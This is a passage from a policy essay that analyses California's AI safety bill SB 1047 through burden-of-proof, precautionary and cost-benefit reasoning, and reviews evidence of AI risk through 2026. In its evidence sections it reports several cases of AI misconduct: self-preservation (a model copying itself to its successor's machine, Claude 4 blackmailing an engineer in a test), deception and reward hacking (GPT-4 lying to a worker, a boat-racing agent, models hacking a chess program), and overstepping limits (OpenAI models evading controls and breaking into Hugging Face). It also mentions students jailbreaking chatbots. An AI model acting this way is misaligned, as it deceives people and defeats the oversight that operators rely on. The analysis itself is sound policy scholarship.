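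Even so, the ban differed from a requirement to prove safety. If the evidence about a model was evenly balanced, a rule like the one for new drugs would keep the model off the market. Under SB 1047, the company could have released it, and an attorney general who sued would have lost on the same evidence. The legislature had also narrowed the ban from models that "can" cause or enable a critical harm, in the June wording, to those that "will" cause or materially enable one, in the final wording.

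### Perjury

The bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, the basis for any exemption and, for other models, compliance with the bill. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

Brookings rejected this, as Wiener had. Perjury in California requires wilfully stating something as true while knowing it is false, and prosecutors seldom bring charges because intent is hard to prove. Brookings acknowledged a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against a company, and the cost of defending a criminal case could frighten even people who expected to win.

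Under the early text, a developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake remained in compliance if it told the division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This clause and the ordinary meaning of perjury both count against Ball's fear that a mistaken certificate would be a felony. But 30 days is a short time to discover that a model has a dangerous ability, and a company that found out later would have had to argue that its original determination was reasonable.

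The August amendments replaced the certificates with statements of compliance and removed the penalty of perjury. A company that lied in its statement would have faced California's existing civil liability for false documents. Brookings thought the change might make little practical difference, since perjury convictions are rare.

### When the attorney general could sue

Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic objected to an earlier version of the bill because it let the attorney general sue for negligence even if no disaster had occurred. Wiener changed this in August, and several accounts then described the attorney general's remaining powers too narrowly. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED said the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Brookings wrote that the state could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

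The final text allowed a civil action for any violation of the bill. Only the largest penalty, calculated as a percentage of computing cost, required harm or an imminent risk, and harm as limited as a single injury qualified.

The bill's text set no such condition on injunctions, which are court orders to take or stop an action. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *Guide to SB 1047*, noted that an injunction would be available where a fine was not, although it also described critical harm as the trigger for fines. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the attorney general would have had to meet a demanding standard.

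The amendments had roughly swapped the conditions for penalties and injunctions. In the April text, the attorney general could seek the percentage penalty without any harm, but a court could grant an injunction or order a model deleted only in response to harm or an imminent risk. By August, the penalty required harm or an imminent risk, while an injunction no longer did. The final bill therefore gave the state less power to punish carelessness before an accident but, as written, more power to correct it.

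### A developer that spends $150 million

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that will use 1.5 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $150 million. The model exceeds both thresholds, so every version of the bill covers it.

Under the February and March versions, a developer has to consider before training whether it can rule out hazardous capabilities. If it can't, it writes a safety protocol, secures its systems and starts training. It then tests the finished model. If the results are good enough, it certifies them to the Frontier Model Division and is exempt from most of the remaining duties. If not, it adds safeguards and decides whether an unreasonable risk remains. The Senate version is almost the same, but the developer can skip the assessment before training. Neither version requires the developer to wait for an official's approval.

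The June version removes the exemption. The company writes a protocol that gives reasonable assurance, assesses the trained model, and sends the division a certificate within 30 days after release. If it releases the model in 2028 or later, it first needs a certificate from an accredited auditor. Under the final version, the company publishes a redacted protocol before training, takes reasonable care in its testing and safeguards, and sends a signed statement to the attorney general after release. An auditor checks its compliance every year, but the release does not require the auditor's approval.

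If the company breaks the rules by releasing the model without assessing it, the final text caps the percentage penalty at 10 percent of $150 million, or $15 million, for a first violation and 30 percent, or $45 million, for a later one. But the company owes neither penalty if the missing assessment has caused no harm and creates no imminent danger. The attorney general can still ask for an injunction requiring the company to do the assessment.

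The court can impose the $15 million penalty if the model then helps a criminal damage a company's network and the attorney general proves both that the developer skipped the required assessment and that this caused the damage. It can also award damages, which might be much larger. The developer does not have to prove that its model was safe.

The April and June versions allowed the percentage penalty even if nothing had gone wrong. They also based it on the full cost of developing the model, excluding labour, whereas the final version used only the market price of the computing. If the company had spent another $50 million on data and equipment, the maximum under those earlier versions would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

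### How far the charge holds

The charge that the bill made developers prove safety was partly right about the versions from February to early June. A developer had to produce a lot of evidence before training, when the most useful evidence did not yet exist, and doubt counted against a developer that wanted the exemption. But a developer could proceed without the exemption and did not need government approval for its model, and the standard required much less than a guarantee of safety.

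The June amendments removed the optional finding of safety and required a similar level of assurance in every covered developer's protocol. They also introduced the auditor's certificate for 2028, which came closer than anything else in the bill's history to requiring developers to persuade someone before release that their models were safe. The coalition wrote its letter four days before the committee considered the proposal, so the letter could not have been about that certificate.

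The charge that SB 1047 made developers prove safety is mostly wrong about the final bill. Developers did not have to convince anyone that a model was safe before releasing it, and the state carried the burden of persuasion if it sued. They still had to produce evidence before release, and they could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

| Critic | Version addressed | Claim | How well it fits that version |
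|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, February essay | As introduced | A developer had to show safety or accept close supervision, and risked a felony if its certificate was wrong | Well on supervision, badly on honest mistakes |
| Hammond, 29 May | Senate version | Certification came too early | Well, though he omitted the second determination after training |
| Coalition letter, 14 June | Text of 5 June | Developers had to guarantee before training that nobody could misuse their models | Badly, since the exemption was optional and needed only reasonable assurance |
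| R Street, op-ed | A version before August, with the Frontier Model Division | Developers needed the state's permission | Badly, though the division could set criteria for protocols |
| Caltech researchers | A version with reasonable assurance | Developers faced a virtually impossible standard | Badly, except perhaps for models that others had fine-tuned |

Someone who holds Thierer's view can object to the final bill without claiming that it reversed the burden of proof in court. The bill required developers to test their models, write protocols and pay auditors before anyone had shown that a particular model was dangerous. Under permissionless innovation, the legislature has to justify even those duties. The four professors who called the bill light-touch thought the scale of the risks justified them.

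## Whether trial and error can handle catastrophic risk

Permissionless innovation relies on trial and error. As Wildavsky recognised, this works only if people survive the errors and can learn from them.

People were able to recover and learn from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Part of the reactor's core melted, but nobody was killed, and the industry changed its equipment and training afterwards. Days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to the magazine American Scientist, in which he denied that it refuted his thesis that taking no risks is the greatest risk of all. Much of the theoretical dispute behind SB 1047 is about whether people could recover and learn from an AI disaster as they did from Three Mile Island.

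### Harms that end the trials

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error fails for existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He classed these risks as global and terminal. Terminal harms kill their victims or permanently ruin their prospects, unlike endurable harms, from which victims can recover. Bostrom called waiting to see what happens and learning from it "unworkable" for existential risks, because nobody would get a second try. He argued that people would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

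This argument is convincing, but it covers very few harms. Bostrom lists Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and both world wars among the disasters that taught people how to manage danger, and he doesn't consider even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan existential. Most of SB 1047's critical harms would be endurable in his sense, since the bill's definition began at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. His argument therefore supports the bill only if the bill's duties would also have made a far worse disaster less likely.

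It also doesn't require anyone to prove a technology safe. Bostrom thinks the sensible core of the precautionary principle is that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if the danger later turns out to have been impossible. He warns that stronger versions, such as rules about who bears the burden of proof, easily become "unreasonably simplistic".

Many harms are worse than a faulty app but fall short of human extinction. Society would survive an attack that killed 100,000 people and would learn from it, but it might have learned the same lesson from a near miss, without the deaths. Bostrom points out that scientists use small meteor impacts to estimate the chance of a large one, and failed safety tests or thefts of model weights could serve a similar purpose for AI. SB 1047's incident reports would have provided some of this information, so they fit Wildavsky's approach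 quite well. However, people can learn less from small failures if a dangerous ability appears only in the largest models.

### Repeated chances of ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) put a similar argument into mathematical terms. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare, extreme events. He and his co-authors focus on ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses all his money and can no longer play.

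A small chance of ruin grows when people take it repeatedly. If each exposure carries an independent chance *p*, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a chance of one in 10,000, the example the paper uses, the formula gives:

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Taleb and colleagues conclude that a risk that looks reasonable to take once is not reasonable to take repeatedly. They argue that because ruin is permanent, its harm is infinite, so even a small chance of it has infinite expected harm, which ordinary gains cannot offset. They would therefore apply the strong precautionary principle to this narrow class of harms, forbidding any action suspected of risking ruin unless its proponents could show with near certainty that it was safe.

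The argument from repetition depends on the chance of ruin staying about the same each time. If that chance started at one in 10,000 and halved with every new generation of a technology, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in 10,000. So the argument gives developers a strong reason to keep reducing the risk, but it doesn't show that every exposure is unacceptable.

A more serious problem for the argument from infinite harm is that giving up a technology can also carry some chance of ruin, because the technology might have prevented a different disaster. Bostrom counts a permanent halt in technological progress as itself an existential disaster. If both choices have infinite expected harm, the comparison no longer favours either, and people have to ask which makes ruin less likely. That requires the probability estimates that Taleb and his co-authors had hoped to avoid.

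They limit their principle to systemic harms, which can spread beyond one region. They would use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because an accident does damage in one region, but not for genetically modified crops, which can spread and crossbreed. They don't discuss AI. By their test, a cyberattack on one city's water supply would be a local harm, while an engineered virus or a model that copied itself from network to network could be a systemic one. SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered both kinds.

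They also agree with Wildavsky that people make progress by tinkering, as long as mistakes stay contained, because "local failure serves as information for improvement". They distrust attempts to prevent harm by adding interventions and prefer to remove the source of the danger. An opponent of SB 1047 could cite this preference against the bill's audits and new board, and a supporter could cite it in favor of the rule against releasing a dangerous model.

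### When a precaution pays

For harms short of ruin, the earlier comparison of the bill's cost with its expected benefit follows a general rule. A precaution pays on average when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the precaution, *r* is the share of that chance the precaution removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the cost of the precaution. The chance and the cost have to refer to the same thing, such as one model or one year.

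Suppose, for illustration, that a precaution costs $50 million per model and removes 10 percent of the risk of a catastrophe, which would otherwise have probability *p*. If the catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the precaution saves $50 billion times *p* on average, which exceeds its cost if *p* is above 0.1 percent. If the catastrophe would cost only $500 million, the bill's threshold for damage, the precaution never saves more than it costs. Even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, the average saving would be $50 million.

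| Loss from the catastrophe | The precaution pays if the chance is above |
|---|---|
| $500 million | Never |
| $5 billion | 10% |
| $50 billion | 1% |
| $500 billion | 0.1% |
| $5 trillion | 0.01% |

This doesn't show that the legislature set its threshold too low, because the $500 million was a minimum and *L* is the average loss across all the disasters the precaution might prevent. If nine in ten of them did $500 million of damage and the tenth did $500 billion, the average would be about $50 billion, and the precaution would be worth its cost at a chance of about 1 percent. Over 99 percent of that average comes from the rare worst case. Deaths also count as losses, and at an illustrative value of $10 million per life, 50,000 deaths would be a loss of $500 billion.

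The rule can also separate objections that critics of the bill often made together. Critics who consider the danger science fiction are arguing that *p* is tiny. Those who think terrorists will ignore the law are arguing that *r* is tiny, and those who worry about delayed medicines are arguing that *C* is much larger than the cost of tests and paperwork. But the rule doesn't help if nobody can estimate *p* even roughly, which is the situation Sunstein's catastrophe principle addresses.

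### The value of waiting

So far the calculation treats the decision as a one-time choice. If people will know more later, it also matters whether they can reverse it. An irreversible choice prevents them from acting on new information, and economists call the value of keeping that ability "option value."

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would bring society $10 billion of benefits if it is safe and $50 billion of losses if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 10 percent. Releasing it now is worth $4 billion on average, because 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Now suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, but would cut the benefits to $9 billion. The developer then releases the model only if it is safe, and the average value is 0.9 × 9, or $8.1 billion. Testing first is worth about twice as much as releasing now, even with $1 billion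 of benefits lost to the delay.

The result reverses if the year of testing reveals nothing, because the developer then faces the same gamble with smaller benefits, worth $3.1 billion. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, explains that waiting is valuable because a company can see how the technology develops before it pays a cost it cannot recover. Waiting loses this value if it reveals nothing or leaves no real decision to make afterwards.

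Both sides of the SB 1047 dispute can argue that decisions that are hard to undo call for caution. Supporters can point out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so the developer should test first. Opponents can reply that a law is also hard to undo, because officials and companies get used to it and the people who would gain from its repeal may never know what they are missing. They can therefore argue that the legislature should wait until it knows more.

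The two cases are not equally strong, because legislatures can amend a law, even if repealing it is difficult, but developers can't recall published weights. Legislatures can also write in an expiry date or let an agency revise the details, as SB 1047 did for its computing threshold. A model that people use only through the developer's website is in between, because the developer can withdraw it but can't undo harm it has already done. Option value is therefore strongest as a reason for testing before an open release. It also supports writing safety laws that later legislators can easily correct.

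In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) studied a developer that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling up is risky because the developer cannot reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator, but it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from harm.

In this model, the policy with the best worst-case result is provably an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A developer that goes slower than the cap does so because it sees value in waiting, and in the model this caution never leaves society worse off. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) similarly concluded that the regulator should raise its limit on research when further research would teach enough to justify the risk, and tighten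 it when worries about safety grow.

These results favour flexible rules over a permanent ban or a promise never to intervene. They don't directly support SB 1047, which set no limit on how large a model could be or how fast a company could expand its use. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume a single developer and a regulator who can enforce the cap, so their model leaves out foreign competitors.

### Broughel and the test of imminence

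James Broughel, a free-market writer who opposed SB 1047, accepted much of this reasoning in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *California’s SB 1047 Won’t Address Existential Risks From AI*, which Forbes published on 5 June 2024. He praised Wiener's "genuine concern for the welfare of humanity" and agreed that the precautionary principle can be appropriate for "clear and imminent existential threats", citing restrictions on enriched uranium and on the everyday sale of grenade launchers. But he thought existential threats from AI were "not obviously imminent". He added that the United States was in a race with China, and that AI's likely benefits were too large for anyone to realistically withhold them.

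His examples closely resemble Thierer's uranium and bazookas and have the same weakness. He would restrict grenade launchers even though they don't threaten humanity's existence.

Imminence is also a poor test when precautions take a long time to prepare. If legislators and companies need two years to pass a law, develop tests and train auditors, they have to start when the danger may still be two years away and may not look imminent to anyone. Samuel Hammond opened his article for the Foundation for American Innovation with a version of this argument that he attributed to the bill's supporters: either the state regulates too early, or it waits for the most severe risks to appear and regulates too late. When to act depends on how long the precautions take compared with how much warning people can expect, so the argument doesn't justify acting however distant the danger is.

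Broughel also objected that the bill would not work or, in terms of the cost-benefit rule, that *r* was close to zero. He argued that developers cannot predict every way an advanced system might go wrong, so a careful assessment could still miss the danger. He added that terrorists and rogue states would ignore the law, and that many of them are outside California's reach. He liked the shutdown and incident reporting requirements best, but warned that hackers might exploit a shutdown switch on a system that ran the electricity grid.

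The point about unpredictable failures is a good reason not to assume that *r* is large. The point about terrorists is weaker, because the bill placed its duties on developers. Even if a terrorist ignores the law, a model may refuse to help him, or its developer may have secured the weights. He might use a foreign model instead, but then the comparison depends on how good that model is.

### Lives lost to delay

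Free-market writers respond to arguments about catastrophic risk by saying that caution also kills people. Thierer (2023) argued in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* that sweeping restrictions on AI could even create new existential risks by depriving society of technologies that would reduce existing ones.

Bostrom (2026) later developed a much stronger version of this reply in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers when to launch AI far more capable than people. He compares the decision to a patient's choice about whether to have dangerous surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to cure disease and ageing.

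In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, unless the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

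That model compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best policy in many versions of the model is to move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. Safety tests improve the results further if decision-makers are willing to act on them. So even this argument for speed supports testing before release, one of SB 1047's main requirements.

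Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths at once, an assumption that favours speed about as much as any could. A year's delay would then lead to about 62 million deaths, or 0.8 percent of a world population of eight billion, but it would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. For a month's delay, the threshold would be only about 0.06 points. SB 1047 did not order a pause of any length, so the reply is a strong objection to the bill only if the bill's duties would have caused long delays or done very little for safety.

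Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, whose loss was a large part of why his 2002 paper treated extinction as so serious. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing* as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

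Some advocates of precaution dismiss the harm from delay too quickly. Taleb and colleagues discuss golden rice, which scientists genetically modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency. They liken using famine to argue for such crops to urging poor people to play Russian roulette. They are right that other remedies exist, such as adding vitamins to food, but people who don't receive those remedies still suffer from the deficiency, and that harm belongs in *C*.

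### Rivals who will not wait

Thierer also argued that calls to pause AI are largely futile because many countries would never agree to stop while their adversaries advanced. Bostrom raised the same problem in 2002, asking whether the world would be any safer if most countries banned a destructive technology and "less scrupulous" ones went ahead.

In the cost-benefit rule, foreign rivals reduce *r*. Suppose that half of the total risk comes from developers the law cannot reach. A precaution that removes 10 percent of the risk from the other developers then removes only 5 percent of the total, so it is still worth having but has half the value. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $500 billion and the precaution costs $50 million, its benefits exceed its cost once the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent, instead of 0.1 percent.

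If the law slowed careful developers so much that reckless ones overtook them, *r* could become negative, meaning the law would increase the danger. This is a strong objection to a long pause by one country. It is weaker against duties that cause little delay, and it hardly applies to SB 1047's requirement to protect models from theft, since a rival that can steal a model's weights doesn't need to spend years catching up.

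### Invented probabilities

The last free-market reply is that reasoning about catastrophe can justify anything. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it outweighs any downside of trying to prevent it, and nobody can rule out a tiny chance. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Steve Fuller compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong might be eternal. He also doubted that people could build anything capable of killing everyone.

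The worry is justified. For a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the $50 million precaution in the earlier example would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe were above one in 200,000. Few people could say whether a new technology carries a risk of one in 100,000 or one in a million. Even careful authors give estimates with little evidence for them. Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes at 25 percent or more, and described this as his subjective opinion.

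Taleb and colleagues anticipate the objection that, by their logic, people should act as if the Loch Ness monster existed. They answer that the monster could harm only people near the lake, so their principle wouldn't apply. This answer excludes imaginary local dangers but not imaginary global ones, so it doesn't protect a legislature from someone who makes up a way AI could end the world.

A better protection is to ask for evidence about each step that would lead to the harm, such as tests of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. Legislators can apply the same standard to claimed benefits, since a one-in-a-million chance that a rule delays a cure for all disease is just as easy to invent. They can also calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify the precaution, then ask whether the evidence clearly puts the chance above or below that figure.

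A legislator who refuses to estimate the probability of a catastrophe still has to make assumptions about the risk. In the example with a $500 billion loss, rejecting the $50 million precaution as not worth its cost means assuming that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000, or that the precaution would remove less than 10 percent of the risk. Those assumptions need evidence as much as a supporter's do.

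## How strong the evidence of danger was, in 2024 and since

Tests can show that an AI model is capable of something dangerous, such as helping a novice grow a virus or breaking into a computer network, but evidence of harm exists only once somebody has been harmed. In 2024 the dispute over SB 1047 was almost entirely about capability, because even the bill's supporters did not claim that a model had caused a critical harm. By late 2026 there was also evidence of what models do without instructions, because AI agents had broken into outside systems that nobody had told them to attack.

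### What each side could cite in 2024

Supporters could cite more evidence about weapons than about any other danger. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener quoted an expert who had tested one leading model intensively and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. These opinions were informed, but an expert's impression of a chatbot does not show what a novice could do with it.

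Supporters could also point to two experiments. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later described both in an analysis of SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons. In a classroom exercise at MIT, students got around the safeguards of several chatbots within an hour and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, with advice on producing them.

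Neither experiment settles much about SB 1047. The drug-design system produced only a list of molecules, and making a weapon takes much more than that. It was also a small, specialised model that the bill would not have covered. The students did not have to make anything, and without a comparison group that used only a search engine, the exercise could not show how much the chatbots had added to public information, which the bill excluded. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that most published studies with human participants had tested only planning and finding information. The few that involved laboratory work were very small or short.

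The critics had the stronger case on cyberattacks in 2024. Wiener warned of attacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banking system, but the specific evidence in his letter concerned weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tracked the hacking abilities of advanced models since 2023. Two years before the institute's 2026 tests, the best models could "barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

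The evidence on autonomous behaviour was suggestive but thin. An AI system trained to play a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. During a test, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and told the person that it was a human with poor eyesight. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, called the risk of rogue AI "significantly overstated" and thought people who worried about it were mostly confusing the ability to sound intelligent with real intelligence.

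Bengio and the three other professors had called the risks probable. In the same letter, they conceded that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, and saw "a real possibility" that some could emerge within years. The evidence available in 2024 supports "possible" much better than "probable". A possible risk was still a reasonable basis for requiring tests to find out whether a model was dangerous, but a weaker one for keeping a model off the market.

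### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, four months after the veto, nearly 100 experts from 30 countries, led by Bengio, published the International AI Safety Report. They described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose ineffective or unnecessary measures. If it waits for stronger evidence, society may be left unprepared, or it may be too late to reduce the risk at all. Waiting is especially dangerous if capabilities improve in sudden leaps, because the evidence may then appear at the same time as the danger.

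The dilemma by itself favours neither side, because it does not say which of the two mistakes is likelier or worse.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the passage twice in their analysis for a July 2025 hearing, first in reply to critics who argued that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation. The staff also thought Newsom's veto message addressed the same problem. Newsom had agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

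After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to supply that analysis. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had warned against SB 1047. The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. This idea resembles the bill's exclusion for publicly available information.

SB 53, as it stood that July, responded to the dilemma mainly by requiring disclosure. The largest developers would have to publish how they assessed catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but the bill set no standard for their safety plans. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, because such duties are a relatively small burden if the danger proves small and produce evidence if it proves large. The same reasoning supports SB 1047's test records and incident reports more than its ban on releasing dangerous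 models, which would have done more harm if legislators had misjudged the risk.

The committee's staff called mass harm by malicious users and loss of human control "less-established risks". They wrote that experts disagreed about rogue AI partly because the evidence was limited, though growing.

### The professors' forecast

Bengio and colleagues wrote that striking out the bill's basic measures would be a mistake, and predicted that this would become "even more evident within a year", when developers released a more capable generation of systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, exactly one year after the prediction.

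More evidence of capability appeared in 2025. In April, a model completed one of the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks for the first time. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's new ChatGPT agent could aid the development of biological weapons.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also listed several new experiments on autonomous behaviour. A model due for replacement copied its own code onto the computer meant for its successor. Models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program. When researchers told Anthropic's Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair, the model tried to blackmail the engineer. All of this happened in tests, and none of it was a critical harm. The researchers had designed the blackmail scenario to be tempting. SB 1047 would have required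 developers of covered models to run tests of this general kind and keep the results.

The working group's June 2025 report is the strongest support for the forecast, because the governor who vetoed the bill appointed the group. According to Wiener's statement in the committee's analysis, the report emphasised growing evidence that AI could contribute to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. But the group recommended transparency and incident reporting, so its report does not show that rejecting the whole of SB 1047 was a mistake.

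The professors also did not say what would count as the mistake becoming evident, or to whom. On the most natural reading, they correctly predicted that evidence of dangerous capabilities would grow, but wrongly expected it to settle the argument within a year. Some of the critics' best evidence came from a large experiment on biological weapons that was still under way when the year ended.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

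Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. One could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

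In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. That difference could easily be due to chance. Models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Other results were more favourable to AI:

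- In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group. This narrowly missed statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly all the sessions the gap was larger and significant.
- The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.
- A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hurt, to 2.62 times.

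The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main measure, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Unlike a real attacker, participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. In other respects, the trial may understate the danger. It tested novices with four hours of training in using AI, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

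The trial used a harmless virus, so it provides evidence about capability, but nothing in it approached a critical harm. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether their covered models could materially enable a biological weapon, but it would not have required a randomised trial. Comparing AI users with an internet-only group suits the bill's definition of critical harm particularly well, because it measures what AI adds to public information.

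Opponents of the bill can fairly say that strong scores on biology tests had made models look more useful to a novice than they were. Supporters can reply that the models helped people get further, and that multiplying a small chance of success by 1.4 could still matter if many people tried. The trial is stronger evidence against claims that existing models already put biological weapons within a novice's reach than against the case for continued testing.

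### Claude Mythos Preview

The evidence on cyberattacks shifted in favour of the bill's supporters. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

Outside tests matter here because a company has commercial reasons to describe its product as powerful. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks. The institute also had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute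 concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It separated two skills that people often confuse, both of which a successful attack needs. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a weakness in software, while developing an exploit means working out how to use that weakness to break in.

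Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months. SB 1047 took slightly longer than seven months to get from introduction to veto. A leap of that size could therefore happen while a legislature was still debating how to respond, which is the risk described in the evidence dilemma.

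The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 organisations, records of serious flaws rose to more than three times their 2025 level by May, but Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that wide access to them would probably force people to fix flaws much faster.

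Other readings differed more sharply. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called on policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk that needed urgent action. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped", but added that AI does not need to match human intelligence in general to cause harm.

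Mythos Preview's high test scores and restricted launch are not a critical harm, but the bill's duties would probably have applied to the model. According to forecasts in the International AI Safety Report, some 2026 models would use about 100 times as much computing as models did in 2023, which would put the largest ones well above 10^26 operations. Anthropic would also have had to carry out the bill's pre-release duties before giving the model to outside companies, because doing so went beyond training and evaluation.

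Anthropic did much of this voluntarily. An opponent of the bill can say that a company restrained itself without a legal duty, and that defenders used the time to repair their software, much as Wildavsky would have recommended. A supporter can answer that the public was relying on one company's judgement, and that the next developer with such a model might decide differently.

There is also evidence of misuse outside the laboratory. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical, but the 2026 edition covered real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. Whether such an attack was a critical harm under SB 1047 would have depended on its target and the damage it did.

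### Agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that no human had directed the dangerous actions.

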